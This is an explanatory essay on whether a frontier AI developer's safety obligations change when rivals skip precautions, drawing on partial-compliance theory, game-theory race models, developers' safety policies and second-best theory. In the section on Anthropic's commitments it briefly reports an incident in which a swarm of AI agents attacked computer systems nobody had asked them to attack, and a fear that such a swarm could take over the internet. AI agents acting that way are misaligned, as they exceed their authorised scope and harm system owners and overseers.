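# Whether Rivals' Defection Lowers or Raises an AI Developer's Obligations

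## What could follow when a rival stops holding back?

The most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, come from a few companies that compete for customers, researchers and investment. Precautions against the dangers of these systems often take time. A company that delays a training run until it has shown the system to be safe may lose ground to a rival that does not, and must then decide whether it still ought to delay. Philosophers have studied the general question of what someone owes when others with the same duty fail to fulfil it.

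By the second half of 2026, AI developers were openly disputing the problem. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other industry leaders said that development needs to slow down. The Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leaders' proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government.

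That leaves open what a company should do if the others carry on. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause that one company begins alone and ends if nobody follows. He was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who opposes stopping unilaterally. As his critic Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Alexander's alternative is for careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, use the lead for safety work, and release their systems just before less careful rivals catch up.

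### Three developers and a safety case

In a simplified case, three frontier developers, A, B and C, are each about to train a system capable enough that a failure could gravely harm many people. Each ought to complete a safety case before it starts training.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer states an objective, argues with evidence that the system meets it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. In their illustration, the developer has to show that the chance of its system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according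 to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and in safety-critical industries the work begins at the start of development. Buhl and colleagues write mainly about the decision to release a system, but they note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run, which A, B and C face.

Suppose the work takes four months, and B and C skip it and start training. They know they ought to do it and have the means, so this is wrongdoing rather than bad luck.

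A can now match B and C by dropping its safety case or cutting it down until it adds no delay. It can keep to its plan and spend the four months on the safety case. Or it can do more than it had planned, such as waiting longer because the overall danger has grown, or paying for some of the safety research that B and C have neglected and giving them the results.

The philosopher Laura Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, follows David Miller in listing the same answers in general terms: do less than your fair share, exactly your fair share, or more. A fair share is what a party would have to do if everyone with the same duty did their part. Valentini doubts that any one of these answers is right in every case. In one of her examples, Sandra is very rich in an unjust society where the other rich people give nothing. She could lift many more people out of poverty at little cost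 to herself, and many would think she ought to. In another, Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but the protest will work only if enough people come, and nobody else intends to. It is not obvious that Jason must go, since he would achieve nothing and attract hostility. Valentini tentatively concludes that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power, so the answer in each case depends largely on what counts as reasonable.

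A's position resembles Jason's in that its safety case cannot make B's and C's systems safe. But Jason endangers nobody by staying at home, whereas A trains a dangerous system of its own if it skips the safety case.

### Full and partial compliance

The vocabulary for this subject comes largely from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* he mostly assumed strict compliance when working out what justice requires, meaning that everyone is "presumed to act justly and to do his part in upholding just ..." (quoted in the reference entry *Ideal and nonideal theory*, 2015). He also assumed favourable conditions, meaning a society developed enough to make justice achievable. He called theory under these assumptions ideal theory. Nonideal theory drops one or both, and partial compliance theory is the part of it that deals with people who do not do their duty.

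Rawls gave ideal theory priority, as May (2021) explains in *Why Strict Compliance?*, because he thought only ideal theory could provide a systematic grasp of the more pressing problems of injustice. According to Valentini, critics object that a theory of full compliance lets us recognise that someone has defaulted but does not tell us how to respond. In the case of A, B and C, "nonideal theory" means theory about partial compliance. Valentini warns that philosophers also use the term in other senses, such as theory that respects the limits of political feasibility, or theory about the steps by which a bad society might improve.

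In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish two questions: what people who are willing to comply should do when others will not, and how to design requirements for people who are all likely to fall short. Just war theory addresses the first question, since it sets rules that a state under attack must obey even though the attacker obeys none. The officials who wrote early Covid restrictions faced the second, because they had to allow for a whole population inclined to carry on as before. A is like the attacked state. A regulator who drafts safety rules for all three developers, expecting some of them to cut corners, is like the officials.

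Full compliance is still a useful benchmark because it shows how much B and C's defection adds to A's burden. If all three developers had completed their safety cases, each would have been delayed by four months, but their relative positions would not have changed. When B and C defect, A's safety case still takes four months, but A also falls four months behind its rivals. Much of the disagreement about A's obligations is over whether an added burden caused entirely by its rivals should count for anything.

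### What A owes, and to whom

"Obligation" can mean several things here, and a rival's defection need not affect them all in the same way.

A has a duty not to endanger others. In their account of the philosopher Liam Murphy's views, Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe the duty not to harm as binding each individual separately. If so, B's recklessness does not directly loosen A's duty, just as one factory's poisoning a river does not permit another factory downstream to poison it too. Defection can still matter indirectly, because the danger that A's training run adds may depend on what B and C have already built. The run might add less danger if an equally dangerous system will exist anyway, or more if each further system creates another chance of disaster.

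A may also have a duty to contribute to a shared good. Examples are research on controlling AI systems and time for governments and the public to prepare, which no single developer can secure alone. The standard illustration is Peter Singer's pond, in which ten children are drowning and ten adults stand on the shore. If each adult ought to rescue one child and nine walk away, the remaining adult has to work out how many she must save. Defection affects this duty directly because it leaves part of the task undone. Philosophers disagree about whether A must do more to make up for that or only its fair share. Defection can also make a contribution pointless, as it would if saving even one child took all ten adults.

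A also has duties that it creates by making promises, and the effect of defection on these depends on what A promised. If A promised "We will complete a safety case before training," the duty holds whatever B and C do. "We will complete a safety case as long as our main rivals do" is a competitor-contingent commitment, so once B and C have skipped their safety cases, A can skip its own without breaking the promise. Real commitments also take different forms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, but he treated limits on the rate of AI progress as something for companies to settle together, with government support.

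It also matters who could complain if A fell short. If B and C had completed their safety cases and A had used those months to overtake them, they would have a fair grievance, because A would have profited from their restraint. They lose that grievance once they skip the work themselves, and if the three had a mutual agreement, B and C can hardly hold A to it. But the people an accident would harm have skipped nothing and have not released A from any obligation, so A cannot justify falling short to them by saying that B and C stopped first.

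A could also tell the public that matching B and C will leave everyone safer than falling behind them would. This is a claim about consequences, and its truth depends on facts about the race, not on reciprocity. People who defend matching often confuse this argument with the one from reciprocity. A might instead concede that matching is wrong but cite competitive pressure as an excuse, which would reduce the blame without removing the duty.

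### Two kinds of race

How much A's restraint can achieve depends partly on why B and C defected and on how they would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers two simple models. In both, B and C count as a single rival for now. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developers themselves, with A's number first.

In a prisoner's dilemma:

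| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for the rival, so two self-interested developers both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

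An assurance game differs in a single respect, which is that restraint by both is now the best outcome for each:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Such payoffs might arise if racing alone would expose a developer to so much danger from its own system that winning was not worth it. A does best by matching its rival's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare.

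In the assurance game, A's best choice for its own good depends on how far it trusts the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains, and assume the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A needs more confidence if B and C are separate rivals who choose independently and one careless developer is enough to spoil the result. It must then put the chance of restraint above about 71% for each, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing 1 + 3*p*, so restraint leaves A one point worse off however much it trusts the rival.

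The models also predict different responses if A moves first and the rival can see its choice. If A shows restraint, the rival races in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3, but shows restraint in the assurance game. If B and C skipped their safety cases only because they expected A to skip, A might get them to complete theirs by visibly completing its own, while skipping it would confirm their fears. If they skipped because skipping is better for them whatever A does, A's example will not change their choice in a single round. Something has to change the payoffs, such as regulation or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

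In both tables, though, A does better for itself by racing if the rival is certain to race. In the assurance game, a self-interested developer has a reason to hold back only while B and C might still be persuaded to do the same. Neither table includes the people whom an accident would harm. The payoffs can show that A loses by holding back or that its example may not sway the others, but not that A is free to endanger anyone.

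Researchers disagree about which model fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, models races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so A might be in both at once. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, and argue that these advocates overrate the prize and underrate the danger. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definitions, the adjusted game is still a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is never worse than restraint and is sometimes better. It becomes an assurance game only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

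*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both games can arise in this model. When the states are nearly level and rate the harm from a catastrophe as low, both race. When they rate it higher, mutual restraint can become stable if each trusts the other. The model also allows for a leader that pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, which neither of the symmetrical tables can represent.

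*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) presents the model closest to the situation of A, B and C, because its players are firms that care only about profit. Each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster ends the profits of both, and it becomes more likely the further the leading system gets ahead of safety measures. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game, and at high levels only mutual pacing is stable. These results rest on assumed payoffs and do not establish which range real developers are in, but they suggest that a prisoner's dilemma could turn into an assurance game as systems grow more dangerous.

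Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Irving sees a related difficulty in pauses that depend on what rivals do, because a company that promises one has to act on ambiguous evidence about those rivals, which companies tend not to do.

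## What have AI developers said they will do if rivals are less careful?

Some frontier developers have said in their safety policies what they would do if rivals were less careful. These policies are largely voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most detailed answer and has also changed it substantially.

### Anthropic's original promise

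Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required safeguards to keep up with capabilities. A later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. A developer bound by this promise would have to finish its safety case even if its rivals had skipped theirs.

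The early editions did contain exceptions for reckless rivals, though they were easy to overlook. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote to the October 2024 edition, it went further and said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

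Despite these exceptions, many people read the promise as unconditional, and Anthropic later described it in much the same way. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company wrote that it had previously committed to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not its rivals did the same.

Version 3.0 ended that commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others carried on without any, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its argument assumes that a lone pause would raise the total risk, which is disputed.

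Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security projects, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish its findings. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. It says each developer should make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

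Anthropic's list consists mostly of work it will do, while the industry's list sets a standard of safety that someone has to demonstrate. If A adopted this policy, it would be promising to work on safety but not to finish a safety case before training. The gap is narrower for less advanced capabilities. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the industry-wide standard.

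### The competitor clauses

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains commitments that depend on what the company's competitors do, covering three scenarios. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Version 3.4, the one described here, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, a term that Anthropic ties to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also qualify if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely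 that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. In the policy's example, if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement in effective scale, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, a doubled rate would bring two such improvements in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when the company has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has done so. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a four-month lead, A could complete its four-month safety case under this clause, but if its lead were only two months, the clause would stop binding it halfway through.

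Under "Competitors have strong safety measures", the lead no longer matters. The commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of safety, and delay until it can. This promise suits an assurance game, since Anthropic commits to restraint when it can see that the others are restraining themselves. It is also fragile, because one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it.

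The "General upleveling" scenario covers smaller improvements and does not depend on anyone having a highly capable model. It applies when a competitor has adopted a precaution that is significantly better than Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to raise its own precautions to match, but it need not delay anything.

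For highly capable models, the commitments to delay come to this:

| Anthropic's situation | Commitment to delay |
|---|---|
| No rival is close | Delay until Anthropic can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safety | Delay until Anthropic is at least as safe as they are |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safety | None |

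The last row describes A's position after B and C have skipped their safety cases. It can also apply to Anthropic when evidence about its rivals is weak, because both of its commitments to delay require it to be confident about them. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

### What Anthropic must do about close and careless rivals

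Anthropic has not ruled out pausing in this situation. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. It added the point about uncovered cases in April, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. This commits Anthropic to seriously considering a pause, but an outsider could hardly show that it had failed to do so.

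The policy is stricter about how Anthropic must justify continuing. The company may use what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. If it does so when the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish a report explaining how its capabilities and precautions compare with its competitors' and how much weight it gave the comparison. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from both the chief executive and the board, as well as the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. A developer in A's position could therefore match its rivals without breaking the policy, but it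 would have to say publicly that it considered the overall danger high.

This situation may soon arise. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations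 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, it is probably in the row of the table where it has made no commitment to delay, or will be there soon, judging by statements from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to find clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. There is also little sign that every close rival has contained the risk. In September Amodei described an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

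### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI started from the opposite case. Appendix A mainly lists situations in which Anthropic must be careful because its rivals are careful or far behind. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI described when it might become less careful because a rival is careless. The framework requires safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities reach levels that OpenAI calls High and Critical. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of capability, on four conditions:

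- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has really done this.
- It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Under the last condition, if B released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, A could weaken its own safeguards but would have to remain somewhat more careful than B. That may not be much of a limit, since if B had almost no safeguards, A could meet the condition with very few. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. OpenAI's clause closely resembles the footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy but sets more explicit limits on how far the company may go.

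Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers provided similar protection.

Meta's framework of the same month had no separate clause for careless competitors, but they could still affect how Meta classified a model. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, if it could not reduce the risk. Once a careless rival has released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique, so the restriction could loosen.

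These companies differ over how much they must confirm, disclose and keep in place before taking a rival's carelessness into account. None of the clauses requires a developer to take more precautions because its rivals take fewer. Anthropic's policy comes closest. When the company relies on marginal risk, the policy requires it to report what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

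Critics saw version 3.0 as a retreat from the commitment that had set Anthropic apart. *Time* magazine reported in February that the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge. The complaint is understandable, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing has serious downsides, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it foresaw that the downsides of pausing alone might become too great. Employees or policymakers who had trusted the company because of the promise lost its protection before they needed it.

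Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and had warned in earlier editions that it might weaken its safeguards if other developers did not take similar precautions.

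The company says the situation that would have tested the promise had not yet arisen when it made the change. That suggests it withdrew the promise rather than broke it by training a model that the rules in force forbade. But this does not fully answer the critics. Other people cannot rely much on a promise that the promisor can withdraw as soon as it expects to find it burdensome. The older exceptions were also narrower than the new policy. They covered emergencies and rivals whose recklessness endangered the world, whereas version 3.0 removed the general commitment before any such rival had appeared. Whether a promise of this kind lapses when others defect is a further moral question.

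The research organisation GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judging that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also welcomed the new risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Its main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, a policy that Anthropic wrote in anticipation of careless rivals would have helped make its rivals less careful.

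Later, in October, Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was not persuaded. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), which discusses Amodei's exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, grants that the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial sacrifice but calls other decisions deeply disappointing. A record of such sacrifices is some evidence of how Anthropic will behave in the cases that Appendix A leaves open, but it is weaker than a commitment because nobody can hold the company to it next time.

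### Slowing down together

By the summer of 2026, the employees who signed the July statement were asking for government help with the same problem, that a company falls behind if it slows down alone. Amodei proposed a plan to address it in his September essay. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the start of the summer because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that behaved as badly as the one in the OpenAI incident, but was more capable, could take over the entire internet.

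The first of its three steps was a unilateral commitment by Anthropic to admit outside evaluators, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and asked governments to require other frontier companies to admit them too. The other two steps depended on coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

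The division follows how much a company would probably lose by acting alone. Admitting evaluators exposes a company to scrutiny but need not slow it down much, whereas a company that limits its own pace could lose its position. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But competition law can forbid even willing rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an exemption from American antitrust law to allow such agreements.

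The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Constantin reports that after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Musk also backed the call, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

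Altman's reply is a small example of a company promising the same restraint that a rival had visibly shown. It fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for the promise, such as the scrutiny it faced after the incident. The reply also concerned the step that required the least sacrifice. Altman had spoken of slowing development together with other companies, which leaves open what OpenAI would do if they refused.

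On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. This does not contradict Amodei's position, since he had asked for everyone to slow down and had not promised that Anthropic would do so first. But it shows that a company's wish to slow down if others do can have little effect on its behaviour until they do.

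### The training delay

Anthropic then went further than its written commitments required. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He added that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

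He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay could use up much of a two- or three-month lead, but it looks smaller compared with the company's recent acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old pace would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it used to.

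Appendix A does not appear to have required the delay, and Amodei did not make it depend on what rivals did. Anthropic therefore restrained itself unilaterally, although it had declined to promise to do so in such circumstances. The restraint was limited, because Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model and did not stop its other research. Lotz reports a similar measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presented this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

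Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which a change of schedule would not explain. The new evaluators might eventually settle these doubts, since one of their tasks is to check whether a company is keeping its commitments.

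The essay did not restore the 2023 promise. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He made one exception, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This November 2026 condition does not mention rivals, but it is much harder to meet than the one in the original policy, which required Anthropic to pause if its own safeguards were not ready.

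He did propose a rule close to the original for the whole industry. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wanted legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic had thus stopped promising to follow such a rule alone while asking for a law that would impose it on everyone. These positions are consistent if the company objected only to bearing the burden by itself.

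Amodei also gave a reason for a careful company to stay near the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety gains are not worth this if even Anthropic's standard is far too low. He also noted that, as Amodei concedes, the strategy works to some extent for a company not in first place. That weakens the case for staying ahead, since Anthropic could fall back somewhat and still influence the others.

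### Coordination and restraint by rivals

Some of the coordination Amodei wanted had begun by the time he wrote his second essay. He writes there that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Going first is less of a disadvantage when companies take the same steps, because each can expect its rivals to bear similar burdens. But admitting evaluators does not in itself limit how fast anyone develops AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a separate policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027.

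Rivals sometimes hold back as well. According to Slashdot, OpenAI had already paused some development work before Amodei published his September essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI during the autumn about as much as Anthropic's delay had slowed Anthropic, but gave no evidence.

A rival that pauses only some of its work is hard to classify under Anthropic's competitor clauses. Under the policy, a careful rival would need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and a partial pause, though a real precaution, falls well short of that. A developer that intends to respond to its rivals' defection first has to decide how much restraint a rival can show and still count as defecting.

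## Can holding back alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it predicted that a careful developer that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones and makes everyone less safe. If that is right, A could do harm by taking a precaution that would clearly be right if B and C took it too. Economists found a similar reversal in the 1950s, when they asked whether a government that cannot correct every flaw in an economy should still correct the ones it can.

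### The theory of the second best

An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of those conditions cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer give the best available result, which economists call the second best.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, goes back over their main example. A small country makes one good and imports two others at fixed prices. If the economy has no other flaws, the ideal is to have no tariffs. To give the goods names, suppose the country makes beer, and its government cannot remove a tariff on imported tea. People then drink too much beer and too little tea. The best tariff on the second import depends on what that import is:

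- If it is sugar, which people put in their tea, the government should subsidise it, because cheaper sugar encourages people to drink tea.
- If it is peanuts, which people eat with beer, the government should tax them more heavily than tea.
- If it is coffee, which people drink instead of either, the best tariff is above zero but below the one on tea. Untaxed coffee would draw people away from tea, while a high tariff would push them towards beer.

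In all of these cases the government should tax or subsidise the second import, though in the ideal it would do neither. The theorem shows only that we can't infer that a policy is best now from the fact that it is part of the best outcome. It does not show that departing from the ideal is better in general, and some departures, such as a tariff on sugar, would make matters worse. Lipsey thought that economists would usually find the second best even harder to calculate than the ideal, because they would need a model of all the other flaws. He recommended piecemeal improvements suited to the situation, which would take evidence and "large doses of judgment".

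The theorem also has an exception. If two parts of an economy do not affect each other, a flaw in one is no reason to change the other. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases.

The political theorist David Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the proof concerns optimisation in general, not just economics. The theorem can apply wherever people judge options by several criteria that trade off. In Wiens's version, the criteria are moral and political. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security either. Many philosophers had thought that the theorem mattered for choosing policies but not the principles behind them.

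Wiens also thinks that political theorists invoke the theorem too freely, since some obstacles to an ideal call only for the expected adjustments. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that the theorem is about ratios between things that trade off and does not hold when each thing contributes separately to the total value. He finds it plausible that if the things are basic goods, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is still the one closest to the ideal. An earlier paper by Wiens, *Assessing ideal theories*, argues that reformers may still aim at an ideal, but that the theorem gives them reason to study causes and compare the options they actually have.

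In the ideal case, A, B and C all complete their safety cases. B and C's defection rules that out, and the theorem implies that A cannot assume completing its own safety case is still for the best. The answer depends on whether the effects of A's precautions are separate from what B and C do. If A's system would endanger people whatever the others built, A's safety case reduces the danger just as it would have without their defection. But if the safety case changes which developer succeeds first, A has to work out the overall result.

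### A worked example

Suppose only the first developer to build a certain very capable system can cause a disaster, perhaps because the first system either goes wrong at once or helps to make later ones safe. The total risk is then the sum, across developers, of each one's chance of being first times the chance of disaster if it is.

In this invented example, A has a 40% chance of being first if it completes its safety case, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it is. B and C together have a 60% chance of being first, with a 15% chance of disaster. The total risk is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11%. A's other options compare as follows:

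| What A does | A's chance of being first | Chance of disaster if A is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes its safety case | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| Pauses until B or C has won | 0% | – | 15% |
| Matches B and C | Any | 15% | 15% |
| Takes even more care and more time | 30% | 2% | 11.1% |

Holding back alone can therefore make the world less safe, since the risk rises from 11% to 15% if A pauses. But it rises just as much if A matches its rivals, because the risk is then the same whoever wins. In this example, the argument against pausing supports staying in the race while being safer than the others, not matching them.

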